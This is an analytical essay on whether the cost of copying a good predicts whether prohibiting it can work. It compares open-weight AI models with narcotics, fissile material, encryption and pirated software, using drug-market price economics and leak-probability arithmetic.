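# Does a technology's copy cost predict whether prohibiting it can work?

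## What is copy cost, and what would count as a prohibition working?

A prohibition is a legal ban or licence requirement on making, holding, transferring or using a good. Governments have prohibited narcotics, restricted the enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, required licences for exporting strong encryption and outlawed the unauthorised copying of software, with widely differing results. One common explanation is copy cost, the cost of making one more usable unit of a good for someone who already has one. Having a kilogram of plutonium hardly helps someone make another, whereas someone who has a computer program can duplicate it in seconds. If this explanation is right, prohibitions should work on goods like plutonium and fail on goods like software.

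In 2026 this explanation appeared repeatedly in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, the model weights, which ordinary software can load and run. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download that file. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that controls on distributing software have limited effect when anyone can copy it without permission, whereas governments can enforce rules on hardware because it is physical. As evidence, Gomes says that the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which exporting states control arms and goods with military uses, works reasonably well for objects that are "material and traceable" and less well for software. Gomes's example of failure is the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when the United States tried to restrict the export of strong encryption. Gomes concludes that weights "resemble encryption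 more than centrifuges" (the machines that enrich uranium), so governance should move to the chips that train and run the models.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) read the same episode in the same way. They write that people usually take it to show that export controls struggle against software that anyone can copy and share at almost no cost, and that open-weight models raise the problem again. But their concern is with countries that depend on foreign AI companies. They advise those countries to store weights of their own, since a foreign government can cut off a service but cannot switch off a file already on a domestic server.

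*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also focuses on hardware, because of the problem of verification. It describes a regime that governments might later decide they need, which would prohibit training above a set size and gather AI chips into monitored data centres. For now, the paper recommends only steps that would keep this option open, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them. It argues that waiting until a dangerous model exists would be too late, because no state could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy, and because running the finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Gretzinger makes the case for hardware most bluntly in *The Chip, Not the Code*, published in a personal newsletter, which says that encryption escaped control because it is mathematics and costs nothing to reproduce, but that frontier AI depends on metal, and "metal can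 be counted, located, and denied".

These statements conflate several properties, none of which is the same as copy cost. Gomes relies on whether an object is material and traceable. Gretzinger's main test is whether a few firms and sites account for all the production. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), policy proposals favour computing power because it is detectable, excludable (a supplier can refuse it to a buyer) and quantifiable, though they tend to assume, without demonstrating it, that such controls are technically feasible. Heroin is as material as a centrifuge, and every bag costs something to produce, but small producers in many places can make it and nobody keeps a reliable count.

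Other writers doubt the hardware half of the claim. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers have adapted their algorithms, enforcement has gaps and a grey market is outgrowing the agencies meant to contain it. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template", arguing that Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones while the controls tightened.

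### The cost terms

Economists who study information distinguish between several kinds of cost. The primer *Information Economics*, an appendix to a US National Academies report on intellectual property, divides them by stage into the costs of creating a work, duplicating and delivering it, and using it.

First-copy cost is the cost of making the first unit without one to copy, including research and plant. For a novel, it covers the research, the drafts and the final manuscript, and it stays the same however many people read the book. The novel's copy cost is the paper, printing and postage for one more paperback, or almost nothing for one more emailed file. Information goods generally have a high first-copy cost and a very low copy cost, a point that *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) takes from the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian. Bread is different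 because each new loaf takes about as much flour, heat and labour as the one before, and having a finished loaf does not help the baker make the next.

Running cost is the cost of using a copy. A television station spends nothing extra to reach one more home, but the viewer still needs a set and electricity. The primer treats this cost separately because the user, not the producer, decides whether to incur it. It also makes a point relevant to AI, that electronic distribution lowers the cost of delivery but usually raises other costs of use. For example, reading a newspaper online requires a computer, while reading it in print requires no equipment.

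Capital intensity is the amount of specialised plant and equipment a producer needs before making anything. Car-making needs far more of it than a lemonade stand does. A capital-intensive product can still have a fairly modest copy cost, since a car costs far less than the factory that makes it. A factory is also an obvious enforcement point, meaning a person, firm, site or shipment on which an authority can enforce a ban.

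Using a consumable good destroys it, so its users need a continuing supply. Coffee is consumable, unlike a coffee pot. If coffee were illegal, a seller would have to meet the same customers repeatedly, and each sale would give the police another chance to find both buyer and seller.

Copy cost, capital intensity and the need for fresh supply separate the four goods as follows.

| Good | Copy cost | Capital intensity | Need for fresh supply |
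|---|---|---|---|
| Narcotics | low | low | high |
| Fissile material (weapons-usable uranium and plutonium) | high | high | low |
| Encryption software | near zero | low | near zero |
| Pirated software | near zero | low | low |

The ratings are rough. For narcotics, copy cost means the expense of producing another dose, which is small but never zero. The low entry for fissile material applies to weapons, which keep their material, whereas reactors use up fuel. A pirated program keeps working without its publisher, though its user may miss updates. The claim is hard to test with the goods in the table because no two of them differ in copy cost alone. Fissile material and encryption differ as much in capital intensity as in copy cost, so a ban that worked on uranium and failed on encryption would not show which property was responsible.

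### Training, holding and running a model

AI models fit none of these rows because making, having and using one are such different activities. In training, a developer feeds a model enormous quantities of text, images or other data. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides this work into pre-training, which occupies a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months, and post-training, which refines the result for particular uses. Training compute is the total number of calculations involved. Holding the weights means having the file that contains them. Because the weights capture what the model has learned, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, anyone with the file can reuse or modify the model. Running the model, or inference,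 means loading the weights onto chips that compute a response to each request. Many people run models without holding any weights, because a hosted model stays on its provider's servers and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. These customers may still be able to copy some of what the model can do by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe weights in the economists' terms: the first copy is enormously expensive to produce, one person's use takes nothing away from another's, and the owner can exclude others only until a copy leaks to someone not permitted to hold it. They also say that nearly all the value of weights comes from combining them with the computing power, data and expertise needed to use them. Woodward and Rogoyski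 make the same point about the largest open-weight models, which need a sizeable cluster of chips to run, so having the file is not enough. Gretzinger stresses that compressed versions of large models run on consumer machines. Both can be true because compression lowers the running cost at some loss of quality. How far running cost limits someone with a leaked copy will depend on the model and on what that person wants from it.

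### Five measures of success

People who disagree about whether a ban worked are often measuring different things. The most modest measure is how much money, risk, waiting and trouble it takes to get around the ban. Gomes judges hardware controls this way, asking whether they make evasion more expensive and complicated, much as a door lock is worth fitting although it will not stop every burglar. Almost any enforced rule will pass that test to some degree. Gomes does not apply it to controls on weights, objecting instead that restriction drives users elsewhere. Part of the contrast between hardware and software in *The Open-Weight Paradox* therefore comes from judging them by different measures.

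Reducing use is harder. A higher price may not reduce it if users want the good badly enough, and use is difficult to observe because a prohibition gives people a reason to hide it. Gomes expects that if governments restricted open weights without offering a supervised alternative, demand would move to unapproved tools inside firms, to providers abroad and to smuggled chips. Recorded use would then fall faster than actual use.

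For some goods, the number of holders matters more than the amount of use. A state with a nuclear weapon changes its neighbours' position without firing it. Barnett reasons similarly that a catastrophically dangerous AI model would threaten everyone, whichever country had developed it. A ban meant to prevent such a threat must be close to complete, and compliance must be verifiable. Copying makes verification difficult even before any weights leak, because ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across different chips and saves more at intervals. An honest developer that deleted them all might be unable to prove it.

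A ban that eventually collapses can still do well if it is judged by delay. Woodward and Rogoyski call the encryption controls a failure, but they concede that a restriction on AI models which ultimately fails "fails slowly", and that a country shut out for months or years during rapid progress suffers real harm in the meantime. Judging the delay means comparing events with what would have happened without the ban, which is hard to know. The narrowing gap that Lawfare cites against the chip controls might have narrowed sooner without them. It might also have narrowed later, since the same article suggests that denial may have spurred Chinese developers on. In that case, the controls shortened the lead they were meant to protect.

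The last consideration is whether control can be regained after a leak. Police can take a stolen shipment back from a thief. A company that hosts a model can monitor and limit its use, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model, but according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it can do none of this with a copy that somebody has downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise describes the spread of open weights as quick and irreversible. Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse and losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but adds that the loss of chips might also be irreversible in practice if they spread widely enough. These ratings support the claim about hardware, though less strongly than Gretzinger's language suggests.

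A ban can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. A drug law might steeply raise the price of a dose without much changing the number of users. Export licensing might delay a program for some years without changing who eventually owns the technology. Saying that either one "failed" means little unless the speaker names the measure.

A ban could succeed on all five measures and still not be worth the harm it does. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. The order cut off access at once because the models were hosted on servers that one firm controlled. Businesses and government users in allied countries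 lost access without warning, at a time when, Woodward and Rogoyski argue, such access was becoming part of national cyber defence. A ban on open weights would do other harm, including the loss of private local use, independent auditing and an alternative to a handful of large providers.

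## Why might cheap copying defeat a prohibition?

*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) sets out economists' standard account of how a ban affects a good that suppliers must produce again for every customer, with illegal drugs as its main example. In its model, a ban can reduce use even if it never puts suppliers out of business, because it raises their expenses, they pass the increase on to buyers, and buyers buy less. The model therefore covers two of the measures of success, the cost of getting around a ban and the amount of use. But it assumes that anyone who wants the good has to buy it from a supplier who bears those expenses, and cheap copying undermines that assumption.

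### How a ban raises the price

A drug trafficker pays to produce the drugs, pays more to avoid detection, and risks losing the shipment and going to prison. Competition keeps the price at the level where traffickers on average just break even, because a higher price would attract new sellers and a lower one would drive some out. The result is a zero-profit condition:

P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

P is the price of one unit, and c is what supplying it would cost if it were legal and untaxed. A is what the trafficker spends per unit on avoiding enforcement, including the inefficiency of working underground, where no court will enforce a contract. F is the punishment for a caught trafficker, expressed as an amount of money per unit smuggled. θ is the odds of capture, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of capture. That probability rises with E, the government's enforcement effort per unit, and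 falls with A. Traffickers choose A to minimize their total expected cost. The formula uses odds because only the units that get through earn money, and that money has to cover the cost of the units that don't.

Suppose, for example, that a dose costs $10 to supply legally and another $20 to hide, the police catch one dose in five, and the punishment is equivalent to $100 for each dose caught. The odds of capture are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the price is $30 × 1.25 + 0.25 × $100 = $62.50. The same price follows from counting doses. Five doses cost $150 to supply and hide, and the one that is caught brings a $100 punishment, so the trafficker has to recover $250 from the remaining four. The $62.50 consists of $10 for supply, $20 for hiding, $7.50 for seized goods and $25 for punishment.

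The ban in this example acts like a $52.50 tax on a $10 good, except that the government does not receive the money. The money instead covers concealment, lost goods and compensation for time in prison, and the government also has to pay for the police. Becker and colleagues therefore argue that legalising drugs and taxing them heavily could reduce consumption more than even a well-run ban, as long as legality did not increase demand very much.

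How far use falls depends on the price elasticity of demand (ε), which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. Suppose the government raises the punishment from $100 to $125 a dose and nothing else changes. The price rises by $6.25, or 10%. If the elasticity is −0.5, buyers take about 5% fewer doses but spend about 5% more in total because each dose costs more. If it is −1.5, they take about 15% fewer doses and spend about 5% less. For small changes, the percentage change in total spending is (1 + ε) times the percentage change in price. Spending therefore rises with price when the elasticity is between −1 and zero, which economists call inelastic demand, and falls when the elasticity is below −1.

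Since suppliers only break even, everything buyers spend goes into producing, smuggling and selling the drugs, or into compensating people for the risks. When demand is inelastic, tougher enforcement therefore draws more resources into the illegal trade even as it reduces consumption. Becker and colleagues think this helps explain why traffickers can afford to corrupt governments.

One estimate puts the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs at about −0.5, meaning that a 10% price rise reduces demand by about 5%. That estimate rests on poor data, and users of addictive goods probably respond more in the long run. *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs*, a systematic review from the Australian Institute of Criminology, finds that the same price rise reduces demand by about 9%, which would leave total spending almost unchanged. *The Impact of Various Tax Bases and Rates on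 Cannabis Consumption* estimates a drop of only about 3% for illegal cannabis flower among American adults. These estimates differ widely, but they all imply that a ban that raises the price of drugs should reduce their use by a smaller percentage than the price increase.

The model describes a market in equilibrium. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, accept it as an account of the long run but consider it incomplete, partly because American cocaine and heroin prices fell while the risk of prison rose. They suspect that many drug markets have more than one stable state, one with few users and a high price and another with many users and a low price. If so, preventing a mass market is easier than shrinking one.

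### When every user can be a supplier

If the production cost in the example falls from $10 to zero, the price becomes $20 × 1.25 + $25 = $50, only a fifth lower. Cheap production is evidently not enough to defeat a ban. Drugs are already close to this case, since Caulkins and Reuter put prices in the producing countries at 1–2% of retail prices in rich ones.

Goldfarb and Tucker (2017) point out in *Digital Economics* that a marginal cost of zero makes little difference to simple economic models. More importantly, digital goods are distinctive because anyone with a copy, not only the original producer, can supply another and still keep the first.

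Someone who copies a program for a friend may not want payment, so the zero-profit condition no longer sets the price. Expected punishment could still deter people from sharing, but it shrinks as the number of suppliers grows. Suppose the authorities can prosecute 1,000 people a year and fine each of them $5,000. With 2,000 dealers, each has an even chance of prosecution and an expected fine of $2,500 a year. With ten million people sharing files, each has an expected fine of 50 cents a year, or half a cent per file if they share a hundred files. Caulkins and Reuter use similar reasoning to explain why most drug earnings go to the lowest level of the trade, where dealers have to recover the cost of their risks from far fewer grams than smugglers do.

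Seizures also lose most of their effect. In the formula, they cost the supplier θ(c + A), which falls to zero when a good costs nothing to make and needs no hiding. Confiscating a laptop doesn't remove the copies its owner has already given away. There is no factory to close either, because the computer that runs a program can also copy it.

Cheap copying weakens measures aimed at users less than measures aimed at suppliers. Becker and colleagues define the full price to a user as the market price plus T, the cost that a government imposes on users directly through inconvenience or punishment. T can be high even when the market price is zero. Someone who wants a free copy of a program has to find one, may worry that it contains malicious code and may risk a fine.

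In the early 2000s, when most people still had dial-up modems, Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft examined where the authorities could attack a file-sharing network. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* lists five things such a network needs: a way to add files, connections between users, storage, devices that can play or run the files, and a way to search. Legal action had worked best against searching. Users of Napster, an early music-sharing service, kept the songs on their own computers, but the company ran a central index. When courts ordered it to block copyrighted songs, the library and the number of users shrank. Later networks had no central index, but a small minority of users supplied most of the files, and lawyers could identify those users.

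Biddle and colleagues expected that if the courts shut down public searching, people would copy files within circles of friends instead. Popular files would still spread quickly, since many people belong to more than one circle and only a few of them need to have a hit song. On this account, enforcement can make an obscure file hard to find but has much less effect on a popular one. Digital technology also affects T in both directions. Goldfarb and Tucker find that it has made information easier to search for, which helps people looking for illegal copies, and individuals easier to track, which can help the people trying to stop them.

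### A flow of doses, a stock of copies

A drug ban acts on what economists call a flow, an amount per week or year, rather than a stock, an amount that exists at one moment. A thousand people who each take a dose a day need 7,000 doses a week, and every dose has to get past the police. If the police intercept nine in ten, users run short every week unless traffickers send more to make up the difference.

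Suppose instead that one person in the thousand has a file, and that everyone who has it tries to give one copy a week to somebody who does not. With no interference, the number of holders doubles every week, so all thousand have the file within ten weeks. If the authorities block nine attempts in ten, the number grows by about 10% a week and reaches a thousand after roughly 73 weeks. The interception rate that causes a lasting shortage of drugs delays the file's spread by only a little over a year. As long as people keep their copies, the authorities can hold the number steady only by blocking practically every attempt.

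A leaked file can supply everyone because it lasts and can be copied. Plutonium also lasts for thousands of years, but it can't be copied, so each theft supplies only the amount stolen. But a leaked file spreads only if the recipient passes it on. An intelligence service that steals a design has good reason to keep it to itself, in which case only one more party has it and the owner may never find out.

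### How long a secret can last

If one leak can be enough, the important quantity is the chance of a first one. Suppose that n holders have a copy and that each has a probability q of leaking it in any given year. The chance that none of them leaks it in t years is

(1 − q)^(nt)

If each of ten holders has a 1% yearly risk of leaking, the chance of no leak in five years is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. With 1,000 holders, the exponent is 5,000 and the chance of no leak is less than one in a billion billion. The first leak would probably come within a month. To bring the five-year risk back down to 39%, each holder's yearly risk would have to be about a hundred times lower.

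The 1% is only an illustration, and real rates may be very different. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates them from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. The estimated chance that any one person would expose the secret in a given year ranged from about one in 250,000 to about one in 4,000. With those rates, the formula gives the following chances of at least one leak in five years.

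| Holders | 1% a year | Grimes's highest rate | Grimes's lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 99% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 71% | 2% |

These rates are probably too low for a valuable file. Grimes deliberately overestimated how many people knew each secret, which lowers the estimated chance that any one of them would reveal it. He also left out discovery by outsiders, but thieves and spies will go to great lengths to get something they can use or sell. He could only study secrets that came out, which may bias the rates upward. The finding that risk rises with the number of people who know is more reliable than any particular rate. Even at his lowest rate, keeping the risk of exposure below 5% allows about 2,500 people to know a secret for five years, but only 125 for a century. Grimes concludes that secrets that last probably do so because few people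 know them, not because those people are unusually good at keeping quiet.

More holders make release more likely even if none of them is careless or disloyal. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the same arithmetic to people who could each release something and who all want what is best for everyone. Each person estimates whether release would do more good than harm, and some estimates are wrong. The most optimistic person then effectively decides. In one of the paper's examples, where release would be clearly harmful, the chance that somebody goes ahead reaches about half with only four people.

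All of these calculations assume that holders leak or misjudge independently of one another, which is often false. If 1,000 holders all store a file with the same software, and the only danger is a 1% chance each year that an attacker finds a flaw in it, they will all leak together or not at all. Their five-year risk is then about 5%, the same as for a single holder. When holders share risks like this, adding another holder raises the chance of a leak by less than the formula implies. But a shared risk may also add to the individual ones. If the ten holders in the first example also faced a 2% yearly chance of a common break-in, their five-year risk would rise from 39% to about 45%.

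### What the four cases can test

The model and the leak arithmetic together make several predictions about the four goods.

1. Enforcement against narcotics should keep their price well above the cost of legal supply for as long as it continues. Use should fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises.

2. Fissile material should stay in few hands wherever governments control the plants and guard the stocks, because each theft supplies only the thief or a buyer. Evidence that one theft had armed several countries would count against this.

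3. Controls on encryption should slow its spread and make it less convenient, but they should not reverse its spread after publication. A lasting fall in the use of published software would be evidence against the prediction.

4. Deleting pirated copies should have little lasting effect on software piracy. Legal risk for users, difficulty in finding copies and better legal alternatives should have more. Biddle and colleagues advised sellers to compete with illegal copies on convenience and price instead of adding more protection.

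5. A secret that is easy to copy can still last for decades if very few people hold it and it is hard to work out independently.

Copy cost alone would not predict the last of these, because it puts a design known to a handful of people in the same category as a pirated song. Biddle and colleagues expected leaks only of things that thousands or millions of people already have, and explicitly set aside military and industrial secrets. The mechanism of the hydrogen bomb is one such secret. It is short enough to explain in a magazine article, but according to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew it until the late 1970s, and each had chosen not to reveal it.

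It came out when staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. The leak formula leaves out this kind of rediscovery, which depends on first-copy cost and on how many people can do the work. Sometimes many people can. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might set off an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments.

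## What has prohibition done to the supply of drugs?

Making cocaine takes little equipment. Farmers pick coca leaves by hand and dry them in the sun, and workers use acid and solvents to extract the drug in pits and containers. But each gram costs money to produce, and traffickers have to keep moving new supplies past the police, with the price rising enormously along the way.

### From farm to street

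The following prices for cocaine sold in the United States come from Miron's *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* (2003) and from Caulkins and Reuter. The prices are from different years, so comparing them gives only rough proportions.

| Stage | Price per gram of cocaine |
|---|---|
| Coca leaf at a farm in Peru | $0.36–0.57 |
| Leaving Colombia | $1–1.50 |
| Landed in Miami | about $15 |
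| On an American street | $100–122 |

Heroin's markup is even larger. Miron estimates that the opium in a gram of heroin costs about $1 and that the gram sells for $844 on the street in the United States.

Caulkins and Reuter note that a courier company would carry a kilogram of a legal good from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, whereas smuggling a kilogram of cocaine adds about $13,500 to its price. Most of that money pays smugglers for the risks they take. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman made this argument in *Risks and Prices* (1986), comparing it to the higher wages that miners and deep-sea divers earn for dangerous work.

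Caulkins and Reuter attribute 33% of the retail price of cocaine in 1990 to the risk of violence, 24% to the risk of prison and 12% to importing, which is almost entirely payment for risk. Seizures account for 8–11%, retail dealers' time for 13% and the wholesale price in Colombia for only 1%. The figure for violence comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when the trade was unusually violent, so it may be too high for other times and places.

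Prohibition is also one reason the drug trade uses little capital, because it discourages traffickers from building anything the police could find and close. Dealers dilute and package drugs by hand, for example, because owning a machine that would do the work much more cheaply is too risky.

### How much of the price is due to the ban?

Researchers before Miron concluded that cocaine sold for 10 to 40 times what it would cost if it were legal, and heroin for hundreds of times. Miron estimated 2 to 4 times for cocaine and 6 to 19 times for heroin. The estimates differ mainly because Miron and the earlier researchers assumed different legal markets.

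The earlier researchers mostly attributed the whole gap between farm and street prices to the ban. Miron points out that legal goods have large markups too. In Boston in 1999, ground coffee cost about 3 times the farm price of its beans, and espresso cost 126–148 times the farm price. Cocaine's street price is 262 times the price of its coca leaf. The ban has doubled cocaine's price if legal cocaine would have espresso's markup, and multiplied it by about 80 if it would have ground coffee's.

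Miron's second method compares the price of street cocaine with that of the small amount sold legally to doctors as a local anaesthetic. The two prices were about the same, but only one American company made the legal drug in bulk, and European manufacturers charged far less. After correcting for that monopoly, Miron estimates that street cocaine costs about four times what it would in a competitive legal market. A similar calculation for heroin gives 19 times. Drug dealers also avoid most of the expenses that legal sellers face, such as taxes, advertising and compliance with safety and employment rules. Miron estimates that these expenses roughly double the price of legal goods.

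Miron is right to count the taxes and rules that dealers escape, but his lowest estimates depend on the comparison with espresso, whose price includes the café's rent and staff. Caulkins and Reuter report that dependent users consume much more than half of the cocaine and heroin sold in the United States. Many of them would presumably buy in bulk if the drugs were legal, as coffee drinkers do for their homes, so the ban probably raises their costs by more than Miron's lowest estimates imply. Even by those estimates, prohibition at least doubles the price. But Miron notes that taxes on alcohol and cigarettes can raise prices two- or threefold without creating a black market, so a tax on cocaine might achieve much of what the ban does.

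Tougher enforcement of an existing ban has had much less visible effect. Caulkins and Reuter consider it plausible that an American cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much. They suggest this happened partly because violence between dealers probably declined, which reduced the pay they demanded for physical danger, and because people leaving prison with few legal job prospects could replace newly arrested dealers. They think most of the price increase comes from making a drug illegal and enforcing the law modestly.

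### Drinking under Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933, the United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks, but not drinking itself. Illegal sellers kept no public records, so Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), estimated consumption from deaths from drinking, arrests for drunkenness and hospital admissions for alcohol-related mental illness. They concluded that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60–70% within several years. It barely changed immediately after repeal, and took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

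The early recovery makes sense if smugglers and illegal distillers needed time to build a distribution system. The lack of a jump at repeal may mean that the law was no longer restraining drinking much by 1933, or that the Depression had left people too poor to drink more. The estimates are indirect, since arrests for drunkenness depend on what the police choose to do. They still suggest that drinking fell sharply at first and then partly recovered, even though the ban never came close to ending supply.

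### Cutting off an ingredient

People can make methamphetamine, a synthetic drug, in small, improvised laboratories. Its main precursors (chemicals that become part of the finished drug) are ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) explains that making these precursors takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, so relatively few producers supply them. Authorities can therefore target the supply of precursors, which take a great deal of capital to produce, even though making the drug itself takes little.

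In mid-1995, the US government shut down suppliers that were diverting precursors to illegal laboratories. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to the drug fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35% and use among arrestees by 55%. In California, hospital admissions for heroin and cocaine did not change, so a general decline in drug use is unlikely to explain these falls. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

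The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were close to their earlier levels within eighteen months. Producers had found other sources. A 1988 federal law regulated ephedrine in bulk powder but not in processed forms, so producers switched to tablets. When later laws restricted tablets, producers switched to cold medicines in blister packs, which were still exempt.

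Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states limited sales of those medicines. Because the laws took effect at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg could compare states with and without one. They estimate that the laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. But they found no change in methamphetamine prices, positive drug tests or drug arrests, apparently because imports from Mexico replaced the lost production. In a later study, Freylejer and Orr found that prices rose by 30–55%, depending on the distance from the Mexican border, but they estimated that imports had prevented most of the increase that would otherwise have occurred.

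*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures regulating the chemicals used to make drugs, and judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. Measures failed when they restricted chemicals that producers were not using, affected only small laboratories or left other sources open. The effects of the successful measures lasted from a few months to at least seven years. In 2006, the United States restricted sodium permanganate, which is used to refine cocaine. The price of cocaine then doubled and the share of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, with little sign of recovery by the end of the studies.

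The count of 14 successes should be treated with some caution, because other events could have affected the results in about a quarter of the studies. At least two of the 14 also overlap. Giommoni and colleagues count the 1995 closures and a federal precursor law that took effect that year as separate successes, but the studies of each cover the same drop in Californian hospital admissions.

### The Australian heroin shortage

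Most interruptions in the drug supply last less than a year or two, but the heroin shortage that began in Australia around the start of 2001 lasted longer. Caulkins and Reuter report that the price of a pure gram rose from $750 in 2000 to $2,250 in 2001 and was still $1,500 in 2003. Overdoses fell by as much as 80% within three months.

Researchers disagree about what caused Australia's heroin shortage. In 2000, police made three large heroin seizures from one smuggling organisation that supplied Australia and Canada. The first two, of 126 and about 100 kilograms, had no visible effect on either country's market. But evidence from the second led investigators to a front company in Fiji. When they dismantled it, they seized another 357 kilograms and removed important smugglers. Caulkins and Reuter consider police action against smugglers the most plausible explanation, because traffickers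 could easily replace lost heroin but not a working route. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg instead attribute the shortage to the Taliban's ban on growing opium poppies in Afghanistan. That is less likely, because most of Australia's heroin came from Southeast Asia.

The number of important suppliers matters as much as the cost of production. Caulkins and Reuter cite a credible account in which American supplies of LSD, a hallucinogen, dried up around 2001 because the authorities had imprisoned a few key producers. Cocaine offers no comparable target, since about a million Americans sell it at retail each year, or some 3,300 in a typical metropolitan area of a million people. Even a large police crackdown there, with a few hundred arrests, would leave about nine in ten local sellers in business.

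### Banning the poppy

The Taliban have banned poppy growing twice, and farmers complied on a large scale both times. According to surveys by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the area planted with poppies in Afghanistan fell from about 82,000 hectares in 2000 to about 8,000 in 2001. The Taliban lost power late that year, and by 2002 the area was back to about 74,000 hectares. After they returned to power, they announced a second ban in April 2022. The area fell from about 232,000 hectares that year to 10,800 in 2023, and was about 10,200 in 2025. The 2025 harvest yielded about 296 tons of opium, down from 6,200 tons in 2022.

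Traders can store opium for years, so a smaller harvest does not immediately reduce the supply of heroin. The UN office estimated that Afghans held about 13,200 tons of opium at the end of 2022, enough to meet demand for Afghan opiates until 2027. A ban on growing poppies may therefore take several years to reduce consumption abroad, even though each dose can be used only once.

The effect of foreign prices on retail prices also depends on how cost increases pass down the supply chain. In an example from Caulkins and Reuter, heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram when it enters the United States and $500,000 at retail, and the import price rises by half. If dealers pass on only the extra $25,000, the retail price rises by 5%. But if their other costs rise in proportion to the drug's value, for example because employees have more reason to steal it, the retail price also rises by half. The evidence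 does not show which is closer to the truth. If dealers pass on only the extra cost, even a tenfold rise in the cost of the opium in Miron's $844 gram would add about $9, or 1%.

Traffickers can also buy elsewhere. Over 25 years, Mexico, South America, Southwest Asia and Southeast Asia were each at some point the main source of American heroin. Caulkins and Reuter nevertheless write that the first Taliban ban apparently affected European prices, and that a Turkish ban helped cause an American heroin shortage in the early 1970s. They describe Communist China's suppression of opium in the 1950s as perhaps the last time an entire country eliminated a mass drug market, and know of no democratic government that has done the same.

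### Opioids without poppies

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, began to enter North American heroin supplies in 2012 or 2013. *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* estimates that fentanyl and its chemical relatives are 30 to 10,000 times as potent as heroin. At the bottom of that range, one kilogram can replace 30 kilograms of heroin. Manufacturers don't need poppy fields, harvests or farm workers, and fentanyl is cheaper to produce than heroin, according to *Socioeconomic and psychosocial determinants of substance misuse*.

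Lower production costs alone would not have changed the street price much, because raw material was already a small part of heroin's price. Fentanyl's smaller bulk probably mattered more. The same package holds 30 times as many doses, so smugglers face less risk of prison per dose and inspectors have far less to find. Midgette and Reuter, in a paper for Brookings (2024), an American think tank, also point out that producers can choose from a wide range of substitute precursors, so controlling any one chemical is less likely to stop production. In these respects fentanyl is closer than heroin to a good that is cheap to copy, although each dose still has to reach its user.

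### Did a shortage of fentanyl reduce overdose deaths?

American deaths from opioid overdoses fell from 79,002 in 2023 to 53,772 in 2024, according to *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*. An early, incomplete count for 2025 was 39,931. Vangelov and colleagues, in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026), suggest that a major disruption to the fentanyl trade, possibly caused by Chinese government action, contributed substantially to the decline. Bloomberg Law's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) identifies tighter Chinese controls on precursors as the likely link.

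Vangelov and colleagues combined government data with discussions on Reddit. The purity of powdered fentanyl that the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) tested fell from about 25% in 2023 to 11% by the end of 2024. Deaths fell sharply in both Canada and the United States, which suggests a shared cause.

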